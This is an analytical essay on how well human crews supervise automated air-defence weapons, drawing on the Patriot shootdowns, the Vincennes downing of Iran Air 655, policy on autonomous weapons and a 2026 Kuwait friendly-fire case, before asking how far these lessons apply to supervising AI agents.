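In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to "establish vigilance at the proper time". In the same message, he described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom and one minute of panic. According to Hawley, who worked on the resulting study, Vane worried that operators were not alert, did not understand what their displays showed and trusted the automation absolutely.

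The researchers spent the summer and autumn of 2004 on the Patriot Vigilance project. They read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people at Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such shootdowns were almost inevitable, so the researchers did not run an experiment or try to reconstruct each button press.

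They traced the two shootdowns back through a chain of earlier decisions:

1. Designers automated what they could and left the operators to handle the rest. Nobody worked out exactly what that would involve, whether people could do it or how to train them.
2. Developers did not fully correct the known classification errors, and warnings about them did not reach training courses or operating procedures.
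3. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 strengthened a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".
4. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions.
5. Crews therefore relied on the computer more than its accuracy justified, and fired when it was wrong.

The Army's own board of inquiry found that crews practised fixed routines for fighting an air battle, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and that the Army judged them by how well they performed those routines. Crews and their commanders came to believe that the crews were ready for combat. But if every missile symbol in a drill stands for a missile, operators learn to respond to the symbol and get no practice in checking whether it is right. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal"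 to entrust to crews with such limited training.

The project recommended that the Army redesign the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. It also recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise a crew needs. A month later the Defense Science Board made similar recommendations and asked for training scenarios with surprise events.

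Vane asked for the study because two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, had hit friendly aircraft. That was unacceptable, but it is a poor measure of how alert the crews were. With only 11 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2% to 52%. Nobody has published how many false alarms the crews noticed and rejected, so no one can calculate what share of the computer's mistakes they caught.

Two shootdowns also can't prove a five-step explanation, especially since the crews who shot down nine real missiles shared the same culture and training. Test reports, inquiry findings and direct observation support the first four steps well. The last is harder to establish because it concerns what the operators were thinking. Hawley himself warns against blaming them too much.

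Hawley's explanation is more credible because he had given much of it before the events. In 1992 he wrote a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. He also told system and training developers to be cautious about using Patriot's automatic mode, but "got nowhere". After the 1991 war the Army instead reduced its crews' experience and training. When he later gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, a senior specialist on the investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The paper could not have predicted when or how often crews would make mistakes, and Hawley accepts that his field is weak at this.

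### What the Army changed

The laboratory kept working with Patriot units for another five years. Its staff observed soldiers preparing for the 2006 test of new software in which simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still too common. The unit completed its scheduled training, but individuals and crews did not reach the required performance. Test planners then rewrote many scenarios to avoid situations the soldiers could not handle. Hawley calls this kind of exercise a "hollow test", which meets the requirement to test but shows little about how well the system and its crew would perform.

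The Army's own evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for, but the formal request to release it mostly left out the training problem. The evaluators could require the programme's managers to produce a plan for fixing faulty equipment, but they could not require a similar plan for training from the commands responsible for it.

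Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new Patriot control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement and replaces the risky practice of putting launchers on standby. Hawley was mildly surprised that design changes like this increased the need for training. Crews had to learn new procedures and when to use them.

The laboratory had also shown an operational unit a different way to train. Expert operators led the sessions using deliberate practice, in which people work repeatedly on cases slightly beyond their ability and receive feedback. Hawley reports positive results but gives no scores. Units could buy the extra simulators afterwards, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. The Army also kept moving people to new jobs before they became proficient, although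 even becoming competent takes several years of full-time work.

Hawley was judging his own team's project, but the Pentagon's director of operational testing independently reached a similar conclusion. After the most recent Patriot test, the director reported that the system still needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. This was about four years after the Army's evaluators first raised the problem.

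By 2017 training included situations like those of 2003, and instructors taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is sometimes wrong. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers who had learned to handle the failures they practised could not necessarily handle new ones. In operational tests, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft, particularly when events departed from the script.

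### Whether anyone can supervise reliably

Hawley concluded that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice. For example, a crew in approval mode that approves everything the computer proposes stops 0% of wrong engagements and 0% of correct ones, so the system fires at the same targets as in automatic mode, only slightly later. A crew that stops a quarter of both kinds is no better at telling wrong engagements from correct ones. The crew improves the computer's choice of targets only if it stops a larger share of the wrong engagements than of the correct ones.

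After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". Even with better training, people can't stay alert for long when nothing happens, and they can't judge when to step in without a current picture of the situation.

High-reliability organisations offer some grounds for optimism. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term for groups that do dangerous, unpredictable work with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic controllers, nuclear submarine crews and aircraft carrier flight-deck crews. Their members stay wary even when things are going well and look for small errors before they grow. Hawley agrees that such organisations exist and would like Patriot units to resemble them, but he found that the units did not.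 He also observes that several high-reliability organisations had to build a separate culture, which often put them at odds with their parent organisation.

These examples show that people can do demanding work reliably, but most of that work is active. A controller directs aircraft throughout a shift, and a flight-deck crew launches and recovers them many times a day, so both practise constantly and soon learn of their mistakes. A Patriot crew, by contrast, might wait months for one real decision. Doing one job well also does not make a whole organisation reliable. The carrier Harry S. Truman had a flight deck of the kind Weick and Sutcliffe admire, yet a cruiser in its own strike group shot down one of its jets.

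Demanding training seems worthwhile. The West Point results suggest that a well-prepared group can accept wrong advice less often, although the cause is uncertain. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* points out that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. Hawley is probably right that passive monitoring will never be reliable enough on its own. A crew that regularly makes decisions, practises with difficult cases and takes breaks has a better chance of noticing errors and intervening, but its commanders should measure its performance before depending on it.

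### Running the test

The test should use ordinary crews on ordinary shifts, because hand-picked operators fresh from a refresher course will do better than the people usually on duty. A simulator, or a real console with its launchers disconnected, can play recorded tracks while another unit handles the actual defence. The crew should know that tests take place, but not when a fault will occur or what it will be.

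Most faults should come from the system's real history, such as a jet labelled as a missile, a false track or a transponder that stops replying. Others should be new to the crew, to test whether they can handle faults they haven't drilled for. Testers should place faults early and late in a watch and just after a change of shift. A stop that comes after the decision window closes counts as a miss.

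Testers also need to keep alarms rare and most of them genuine, since people who expect a fault every few minutes will look for one. This makes the test slow. If each watch has one alarm and one alarm in five is wrong, collecting 100 wrong alarms would take 500 watches, or about 17 days for ten consoles running three watches a day. A crew that stops 9 wrong engagements out of 10 might have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, while stopping 90 out of 100 narrows the range to between 82% and 95%. If the longer test is impractical, testers can run busier sessions as well as a few quiet ones, and compare the results to estimate how much the extra alarms improve performance.

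The test needs two scores, one for errors that crews miss and one for correct actions that they wrongly stop. The table shows four imaginary crews who each face 100 alarms, 80 from real missiles and 20 from friendly aircraft.

| Crew | Attacks on friendly aircraft stopped, out of 20 | Attacks on real missiles stopped, out of 80 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% |
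| Stops everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Stops a quarter at random | 5 | 20 | 65% |
| Checks each alarm | 16 | 8 | 88% |

Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of supervision. The crew that approves everything scores 80%, and would score 95% if only 5 of the 100 alarms were friendly aircraft. The crew that checks each alarm saves 16 friendly aircraft but leaves 8 missiles unopposed. That is better than full automation only if a missile that gets through does, on average, less than twice as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Before they see the results, commanders should decide how many errors of each kind they will accept.

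After each watch, testers should ask the crew what they noticed and check which track data they opened. An operator who never looked at the track probably had a lapse of attention or trusted the label. One who looked and saw nothing odd may need better information or training, and one who had doubts but stayed silent may need clearer permission to object. Questionnaires can't replace the test, because operators who don't understand a new function may not realise what they are missing. Testers should repeat the test every few months and after any major software change, because crews forget skills they don't use and experienced people move to other jobs.

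## Choosing between approval, veto and preset limits

Approval, veto and preset limits each depend on human work at a different time, and each fails differently when people do that work badly.

| Form | What people have to do | If they do nothing | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Judge each target before the shot | Nothing fires | They approve a wrong target, or answer too late to stop a real one |
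| Veto | Notice a wrong shot and stop it | The system fires | Nobody notices, or nobody has time to act |
| Preset limits | Predict what the system will meet | The system fires inside the limits | The situation changes, or the limits shut out a real threat |

Which failure is worst depends on the battle. If a crew sees one doubtful track a week, a few seconds' delay does little harm, but a wrong shot may kill friendly forces. If 20 missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on checking each one will let most of them through.

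### When waiting for a person pays

Waiting for a person to approve each shot is worth it when:

wrong shots avoided × harm from each > real threats missed or hit too late × harm from each

Suppose a computer reports several missiles at once, and one of them is really a friendly jet. The crew has 60 seconds before it is too late to fire and needs 15 seconds to check each alarm, so it can check four. A check stops 80% of wrong shots but also 10% of right ones. Every interceptor hits its target, and losing the jet does as much harm as letting one missile through.

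With three real missiles there are four alarms, and the crew can check them all. Compared with a computer that fires at everything immediately, approval saves 0.8 jets on average and lets through 0.3 missiles, so waiting for approval is the better choice. With four real missiles there are five alarms, and the crew leaves one unchecked. Approval then saves 0.84 jets but lets through 1.12 missiles, so firing immediately is better.

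The table gives the expected losses, counting the jet and the missiles that get through. In the last column, the computer holds each shot until the last useful moment and then fires unless the crew has vetoed it.

| Real missiles in the raid | Approval | Computer fires at once | Computer waits, crew can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
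| 8 | 4.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.74 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

A veto with a built-in delay does at least as well as approval in every row, because the system still fires an interceptor at any alarm the crew doesn't get to. However, the delay leaves no time for a second shot if the first one misses. Above eight missiles, even a veto does more harm than good, because almost every alarm is real and the crew's mistaken vetoes outweigh the small chance that it finds the jet.

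The raid size at which immediate fire becomes better than approval depends on the assumptions. If losing the jet is three times as bad as letting a missile through, approval is better for raids of up to five missiles. If a friendly jet is among the alarms in only one raid out of ten, immediate fire is slightly better even against a single missile. Commanders have to choose a mode before they know how big the raid will be, so they need good estimates of both the threat and the friendly traffic.

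The calculation assumes that the crew is right more often than not. In the worst case on record, a crew had full control of the decision and made the wrong one, even though its computer had the correct data.

### How a crew approved the attack on Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew identified the aircraft, a headquarters agreed to the attack, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself.

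Flight 655 was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. It took off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of Vincennes's two guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

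The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded the airliner's position, height, speed and IFF replies, and many of the operators' button presses. Distances here are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Zulu time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
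|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the Bandar Abbas runway, 47 miles away, sending a civilian IFF code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet; civilian code only | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
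| 06:52 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire and the ship keeps sending warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away at 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 11 to 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet and 385 knots | The first missile launches |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

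The airliner climbed steadily throughout, inside its assigned airway. The crew came to believe that it was a fighter diving at them.

The fighter label probably came from an aircraft parked on the ground. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence linked them to a particular military IFF code. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but his IFF set kept receiving signals from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds, because an operator had to move its range setting by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. A military aircraft at the airport could therefore have sent the reply that the supervisor attributed to the airliner. Aegis never attached a military code to the airliner's track.

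According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor in the crew did look for the aircraft in the published flight schedule and reported that there was no such flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the flight was late.

Investigators had more trouble explaining the reported descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. Fogarty's team also offered a simpler possibility, that the operator had confused range with altitude, or had called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Two details favour this explanation. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, and the operator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Mistaking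 miles for thousands of feet would produce both figures.

The report from Vincennes after the shootdown gave the airliner's height as 7,800 feet and its speed as 445 knots. The tapes show the aircraft at 7,800 feet only about half a minute after the missile hit, as the wreckage fell. The speed may have come from another aircraft. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched to the number another ship had given it, 4131. A British destroyer briefly transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up that number for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up in the data link, but an operator could still have read the wrong track.

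### Several approvals based on one mistake

The decision to attack passed through several people, but their approvals were not independent, so they did less to prevent a mistake than they should have. Headquarters was told that the aircraft was an F-14 and, with no time to verify this, agreed to the shot on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who relied on the operators' spoken reports.

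The adviser could have seen the true altitude on his console. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted. The ship's large shared screens did not show altitude in real time, so others in the room could not easily notice the contradiction. Rogers had also moved this experienced officer out of coordinating the ship's own air defence and left the job to a much less experienced one. Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check.

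The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had better information than Vincennes. Its operators saw the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, and at least two of them took it for an airliner. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship and turned his attention elsewhere, and nobody on board persuaded Vincennes to stop.

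The warnings were also a poor test. Vincennes sent several on military and civilian distress frequencies, but some addressed an "Iranian F-14" or an "Iranian fighter", and an airline pilot had no reason to think that meant him. Investigators thought he was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen. The Vincennes crew still counted his silence against him, as the Patriot crew later counted the lack of a transponder reply against the Tornado.

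Past experience also suggested to the crew that the aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. A sailor could easily conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military. But the ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July.

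### How many minutes the captain had

The ship detected the aircraft about seven minutes before the decision to fire. Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds from learning of a possible threat, according to Fogarty's team. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was close to 10 miles away.

Seven minutes was plenty of time for someone on the ship to read the aircraft's altitude twice and see that it was rising. Three minutes would have been enough for Rogers to ask for those readings if he had not also been fighting a gun battle. The last minute was too short to reassess what the aircraft was once everyone around him believed it was an F-14.

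Rogers had reason not to wait much longer. Iranian aircraft could carry Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and his ship's missiles became less effective inside 10 miles. At 385 knots, the aircraft would have covered the last 10 miles in just over a minute and a half. He had already let it pass the 20-mile point where he had said he would fire, because the ship had picked up no fighter radar.

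A delay helps only if the person deciding receives the information that arrives in the meantime. In the Tornado case, waiting would probably have helped because the computer would have corrected its label. On Vincennes, the recorded evidence improved as the airliner climbed, but the spoken reports got worse.

Approving the shot was also clumsy, which could have been fatal if the attack had been real. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a targeting radar while he waited for the inexperienced officer to finish the authorisation. That officer repeatedly pressed "engage" when prompted to choose a weapon.

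### Whether the mistakes changed the outcome

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. He reasoned that an attacker might send a civilian code, fly along an airway or stay at 13,000 feet until the last moment, and this aircraft kept approaching without answering. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's team wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from Aegis.

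Crist and Fogarty have the better case. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because a piece of evidence was missing, so evidence could still change his mind. He listed falling altitude and rising speed among his reasons for firing. He might have fired without them, but he would have had a weaker argument for firing then.

The cost rule shows how strong the argument needed to be. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Suppose Rogers had known that the aircraft was either an airliner with 290 people on board or a fighter whose attack would kill 37. If every life counts equally, firing does less expected harm only above this level of certainty that it is a fighter:

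290 ÷ (290 + 37) ≈ 89%

The threshold would be even higher if the fighter might miss, and lower if a captain gives extra weight to his own crew or if an attack could kill many more people. Crowe's argument shows that nobody could rule out a fighter, which is much weaker than showing an 89% chance that the aircraft was one.

All three reviews accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had heard, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Crowe recommended a large-screen display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The display change seems more useful than the tests, because it would have let everyone in the room see that the aircraft's movement contradicted what Rogers was hearing.

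Aegis recorded a civilian code and a climb, but people had to work out what those meant. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. Some later accounts, including the West Point study, credit it with identifying the airliner, which can mislead readers into concluding that the computer should have made the decision.

A computer would also have needed a firing rule. The ship's automatic rule for labelling fast aircraft as enemies began at 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed, so it would not have applied to Flight 655. But the regional command had instructed ships to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". A computer programmed to fire at any assumed enemy within 10 miles would have shot down the airliner even if nobody had misread its altitude. Crist ordered the labelling instruction corrected.

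### Why Patriot's automatic mode suited missiles better than crowded airspace

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system with a very different job. Safeguard was meant to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack "at the edge of space", as Hawley puts it, where hardly anything friendly flies. The warheads would have come too fast for people to judge one by one, and missing one could have meant losing a city, so under the cost rule almost all of the harm would have come from waiting.

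Patriot works lower down, where missiles share the airspace with fighters, tankers, helicopters and airliners. Its automatic mode was what engineers call brittle, meaning that it could not deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous tracks. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode was unsuitable for use against ordinary aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The designers had included the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

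From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which strengthened the case for automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army left the war more confident in automatic mode.

In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and reported that the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude made them moderately difficult targets.

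That is strong evidence that Patriot could do the job its automatic mode was for, but weaker evidence that the crews needed the mode all the time, because missiles came only about once every three days on average. The Board thought that largely automatic operation was necessary for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to that war. In the earlier example, this is like choosing the best mode for a raid of 12 missiles and then leaving it on while missiles arrive one at a time.

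Tighter supervision is not always better, because a crew that is "too closely on-the-loop", in Hawley's phrase, can hold the automation back too much in a mass attack. In the last row of the table, the crew's vetoes do more harm than they prevent. The decision after the second shootdown to withdraw Patriot's authority to fire carried a similar risk.

A battery that may or may not face a large raid needs both an approval mode and an automatic mode. It also needs a clear rule for switching between them, which is itself a limit set in advance. For example, the battery could require approval by default, and switch to automatic fire against ballistic missiles only when another sensor has confirmed a large raid.

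### Setting limits before the system runs

Close-in guns leave little alternative to preset limits. Suppose a ship's gun can hit a missile from 1.5 km away. A missile flying at 290 metres per second covers that distance in about 5 seconds, and one at 850 metres per second takes less than 2. The crew makes its useful decisions beforehand, when it chooses whether to turn on automatic fire and which directions and speeds count as threatening. Vincennes had two close-in guns on the day it shot down Flight 655. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on.

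A short range limits how many aircraft such a gun can hit by mistake, but it does not protect people standing nearby, as the accident at Lohatla showed.

For a weapon with a longer reach, limits on area and duration reduce the number of friendly aircraft it can misjudge:

wrong targets expected = friendly flights per hour in the area × hours in automatic mode × share misclassified

Suppose 20 friendly flights an hour pass through a battery's area and the computer mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for a missile. If the battery spends 30 days in automatic mode, it will wrongly target about 14 aircraft. Using the mode only during 10 hours of missile warnings lowers the expected number to 0.2, and also halving the area lowers it to 0.1. These limits reduce errors without requiring anyone to make better decisions under pressure. The drawback is that the battery will react more slowly to a missile that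 arrives outside the chosen hours or area.

Limits on target type can be more selective. A rule allowing automatic fire only at objects faster than 1,150 knots (about 590 metres per second) would exclude airliners and returning jets. It would also exclude many cruise missiles, so the crew would have to handle those another way. The rule would not prevent every error. If radar interference created the ballistic missile track that led to Lieutenant White's death, as Hawley believes, that track could have been fast enough to qualify for automatic fire.

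Safe corridors use position in the same way, but they protect an aircraft only if the firing rules count being inside one as evidence that the aircraft is harmless. Flight 655 was inside an airway 20 nautical miles wide, about 3.4 miles from its centreline. The ship's display drew the airway as a single line, and Rogers had previously seen airliners fly exactly along the middle. He therefore treated the small deviation as suspicious, and it became a reason to fire.

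Crowe gave little weight to the aircraft being in a commercial airway, because an attacker might use one as a disguise and Iranian military aircraft did sometimes follow commercial routes. Eighteen air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, so a ban on firing into any of them would have left ships exposed across much of the Gulf. A ban is easier to justify for the corridors that the Defense Science Board later proposed for returning military jets, because commanders can keep them few and narrow and change them often.

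All of these limits depend on a forecast. The label "assumed enemy" for every track from Iran covered flights from an airport with ten scheduled civilian departures that day, though it may have seemed a sensible precaution to the people who wrote it. Whoever sets a limit should list the innocent things that could cross it, and say who will revise it when the traffic changes.

### What the policies ask for

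The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. It expected future wars to be harder than the one in Iraq, with crews defending against aircraft and missiles at the same time. More friendly and enemy aircraft would strengthen the case for human judgement, but larger missile raids would leave less time for it. The Board's proposal therefore works best if crews can control aircraft and missile engagements separately.

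SpaceNews reported that Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, thought operators could have more say in the decision to fire without adding too much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped the shootdowns would not lead to changes that slowed future operations, and said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Coyle's view fits the 2003 war better, because the crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, but Spring's concern about delay matters more in larger raids.

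American policy leaves the choice of mode largely open. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify a mode or how many seconds a person must have to decide. The first version, from 2012, listed causes of unintended attacks, including human error, failed interaction between people and machines, poor communications and faulty software, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 involved most of these causes.

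An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) stressed that the revised directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The flexibility is reasonable for air defence, because no single fixed rule would suit both a lone doubtful track and a mass raid. But it also lets a military service claim that almost any arrangement is appropriate, unless someone measures what the operators can do.

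The 2026 memorandum that ordered a new version within 90 days also requires an annual review, as CSIS notes. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. An annual review could help if it draws on test results and accidents. It could also gradually loosen the requirements through changes too small to attract attention.

The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think this kind of gradual loosening has already happened. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of building and operating automated air defences have lowered the standard of human control that states treat as normal. No government had to announce the change. Each new system gave its operators a little less time and understanding, and people came to accept the result because it was already in service. On this view, diplomats who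 cite existing air defences as proof that human control works are starting from a standard that is already too low.

Hawley's experience supports much of Bode and Watts's argument, since he found that about 20 years of requiring "positive human control" had little effect on how people built or used American air defences. But the U.S. military tightened human control after 2003, when it restricted Patriot's authority to fire and later added a control that requires consent for each engagement. The crew of the Vincennes also had far more control than a Patriot crew in automatic mode and still killed 290 people, so the accidents don't show that a return to older, more manual practice would be safe. Bode and Watts are most convincing about what officials accept as control on paper.

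In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate.

The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", along with language that would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only where necessary. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions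 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remained unsettled.

Løvold supports a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, as does the headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). His account of the final night puts more of the immediate responsibility on Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Opponents of new rules can argue that a detailed treaty could ban defences that save lives, and that existing humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, though that law doesn't specify how long a commander may leave automatic mode on, or over what area. The deleted "prohibitions and restrictions" could have become preset limits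 on both that bound every party, but for now each government sets its own.

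## Judging how far the weapons evidence applies to AI agents

The shootdowns can help people plan how to supervise AI agents only if the evidence is sound and supervising air defences is enough like supervising agents. The evidence is good for identifying ways supervision can fail, but much weaker for estimating how often it does.

### What the investigations leave out

Investigators study engagements that went wrong. When an operator correctly rejects a false alarm, there is usually no inquiry, so nobody knows how many mistakes supervisors have prevented. In 2003, Patriot crews failed to stop two mistaken attacks on friendly jets. They caught none of the computers' mistakes if those were the only two, but 99% of them if there were 200.

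A single well-documented case can still prove that something is possible. Lieutenant White's death showed that an order to ready the launchers could cause a missile to fire, and that would remain true however many nights passed without an accident. A few failures are weaker evidence of which conditions make failure likely, because the same conditions may be just as common when nothing goes wrong.

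Coincidences are also likely in so few cases. Suppose investigators look at eight conditions, such as a recent change of shift or a missing data link. Each is present in half of all engagements, independently of the others, and none has any effect. The chance that at least one of them turns up in all four main shootdowns is:

1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)⁸ ≈ 40%

All four crews were also American and used either Patriot or Aegis, so the cases are weak evidence about other countries' training and equipment.

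Secrecy may also bias the evidence. The U.S. Navy blacked out much of the Gettysburg report, and South Africa's defence force withheld its full report on Lohatla. Armed forces have most reason to hide how well their radars work, what their software gets wrong and when crews may fire. They have less reason to hide a captain's poor judgement, so public reports may make human mistakes look more important than they were.

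Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the Gettysburg shootdown. But other ships had the same IFF software problem and, as far as the public knows, did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. A fairer test of the crew's judgement would give experienced officers the recorded data from several engagements, some of them real attacks, without telling them the outcomes. If most of those officers also fired at the friendly jet, the fault would lie mainly with the information the crew had.

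### The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait

A case from 2026 shows how easily people can draw a lesson about automation before they know whether automation was involved. Just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake.

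Ryan notes in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that the early official statements did not specify which kind of weapon was responsible. Rumours blamed a missile battery on the ground, but a country's fighters are also part of its air defences.

The Wall Street Journal soon reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country. The Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports, according to TWZ's March 2026 article on the Kuwaiti jet. TWZ found the account plausible because small missiles fired from behind would help explain how everyone survived.

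Two days after the Journal's report, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still said a Kuwaiti Patriot was probably responsible. The article mentioned the account blaming a fighter jet and acknowledged that the cause might never be known, but used the incident to warn about AI anyway.

Better evidence that the fighter was responsible emerged the next day. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video, apparently genuine but unconfirmed, that shows an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together in the same frame. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three.

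The Journal's three sources may all have relied on the same initial reports, in which case they count as little more than one. The video is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on those reports. A fighter is therefore the more likely explanation, but nobody has explained publicly why its pilot fired. In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still called the single-fighter account uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots told state television that their own low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis, though they had an interest in claiming credit.

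As of 6 December 2026, neither government appears to have published a final finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. According to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), the Service's researchers work from open sources and cannot see classified damage assessments.

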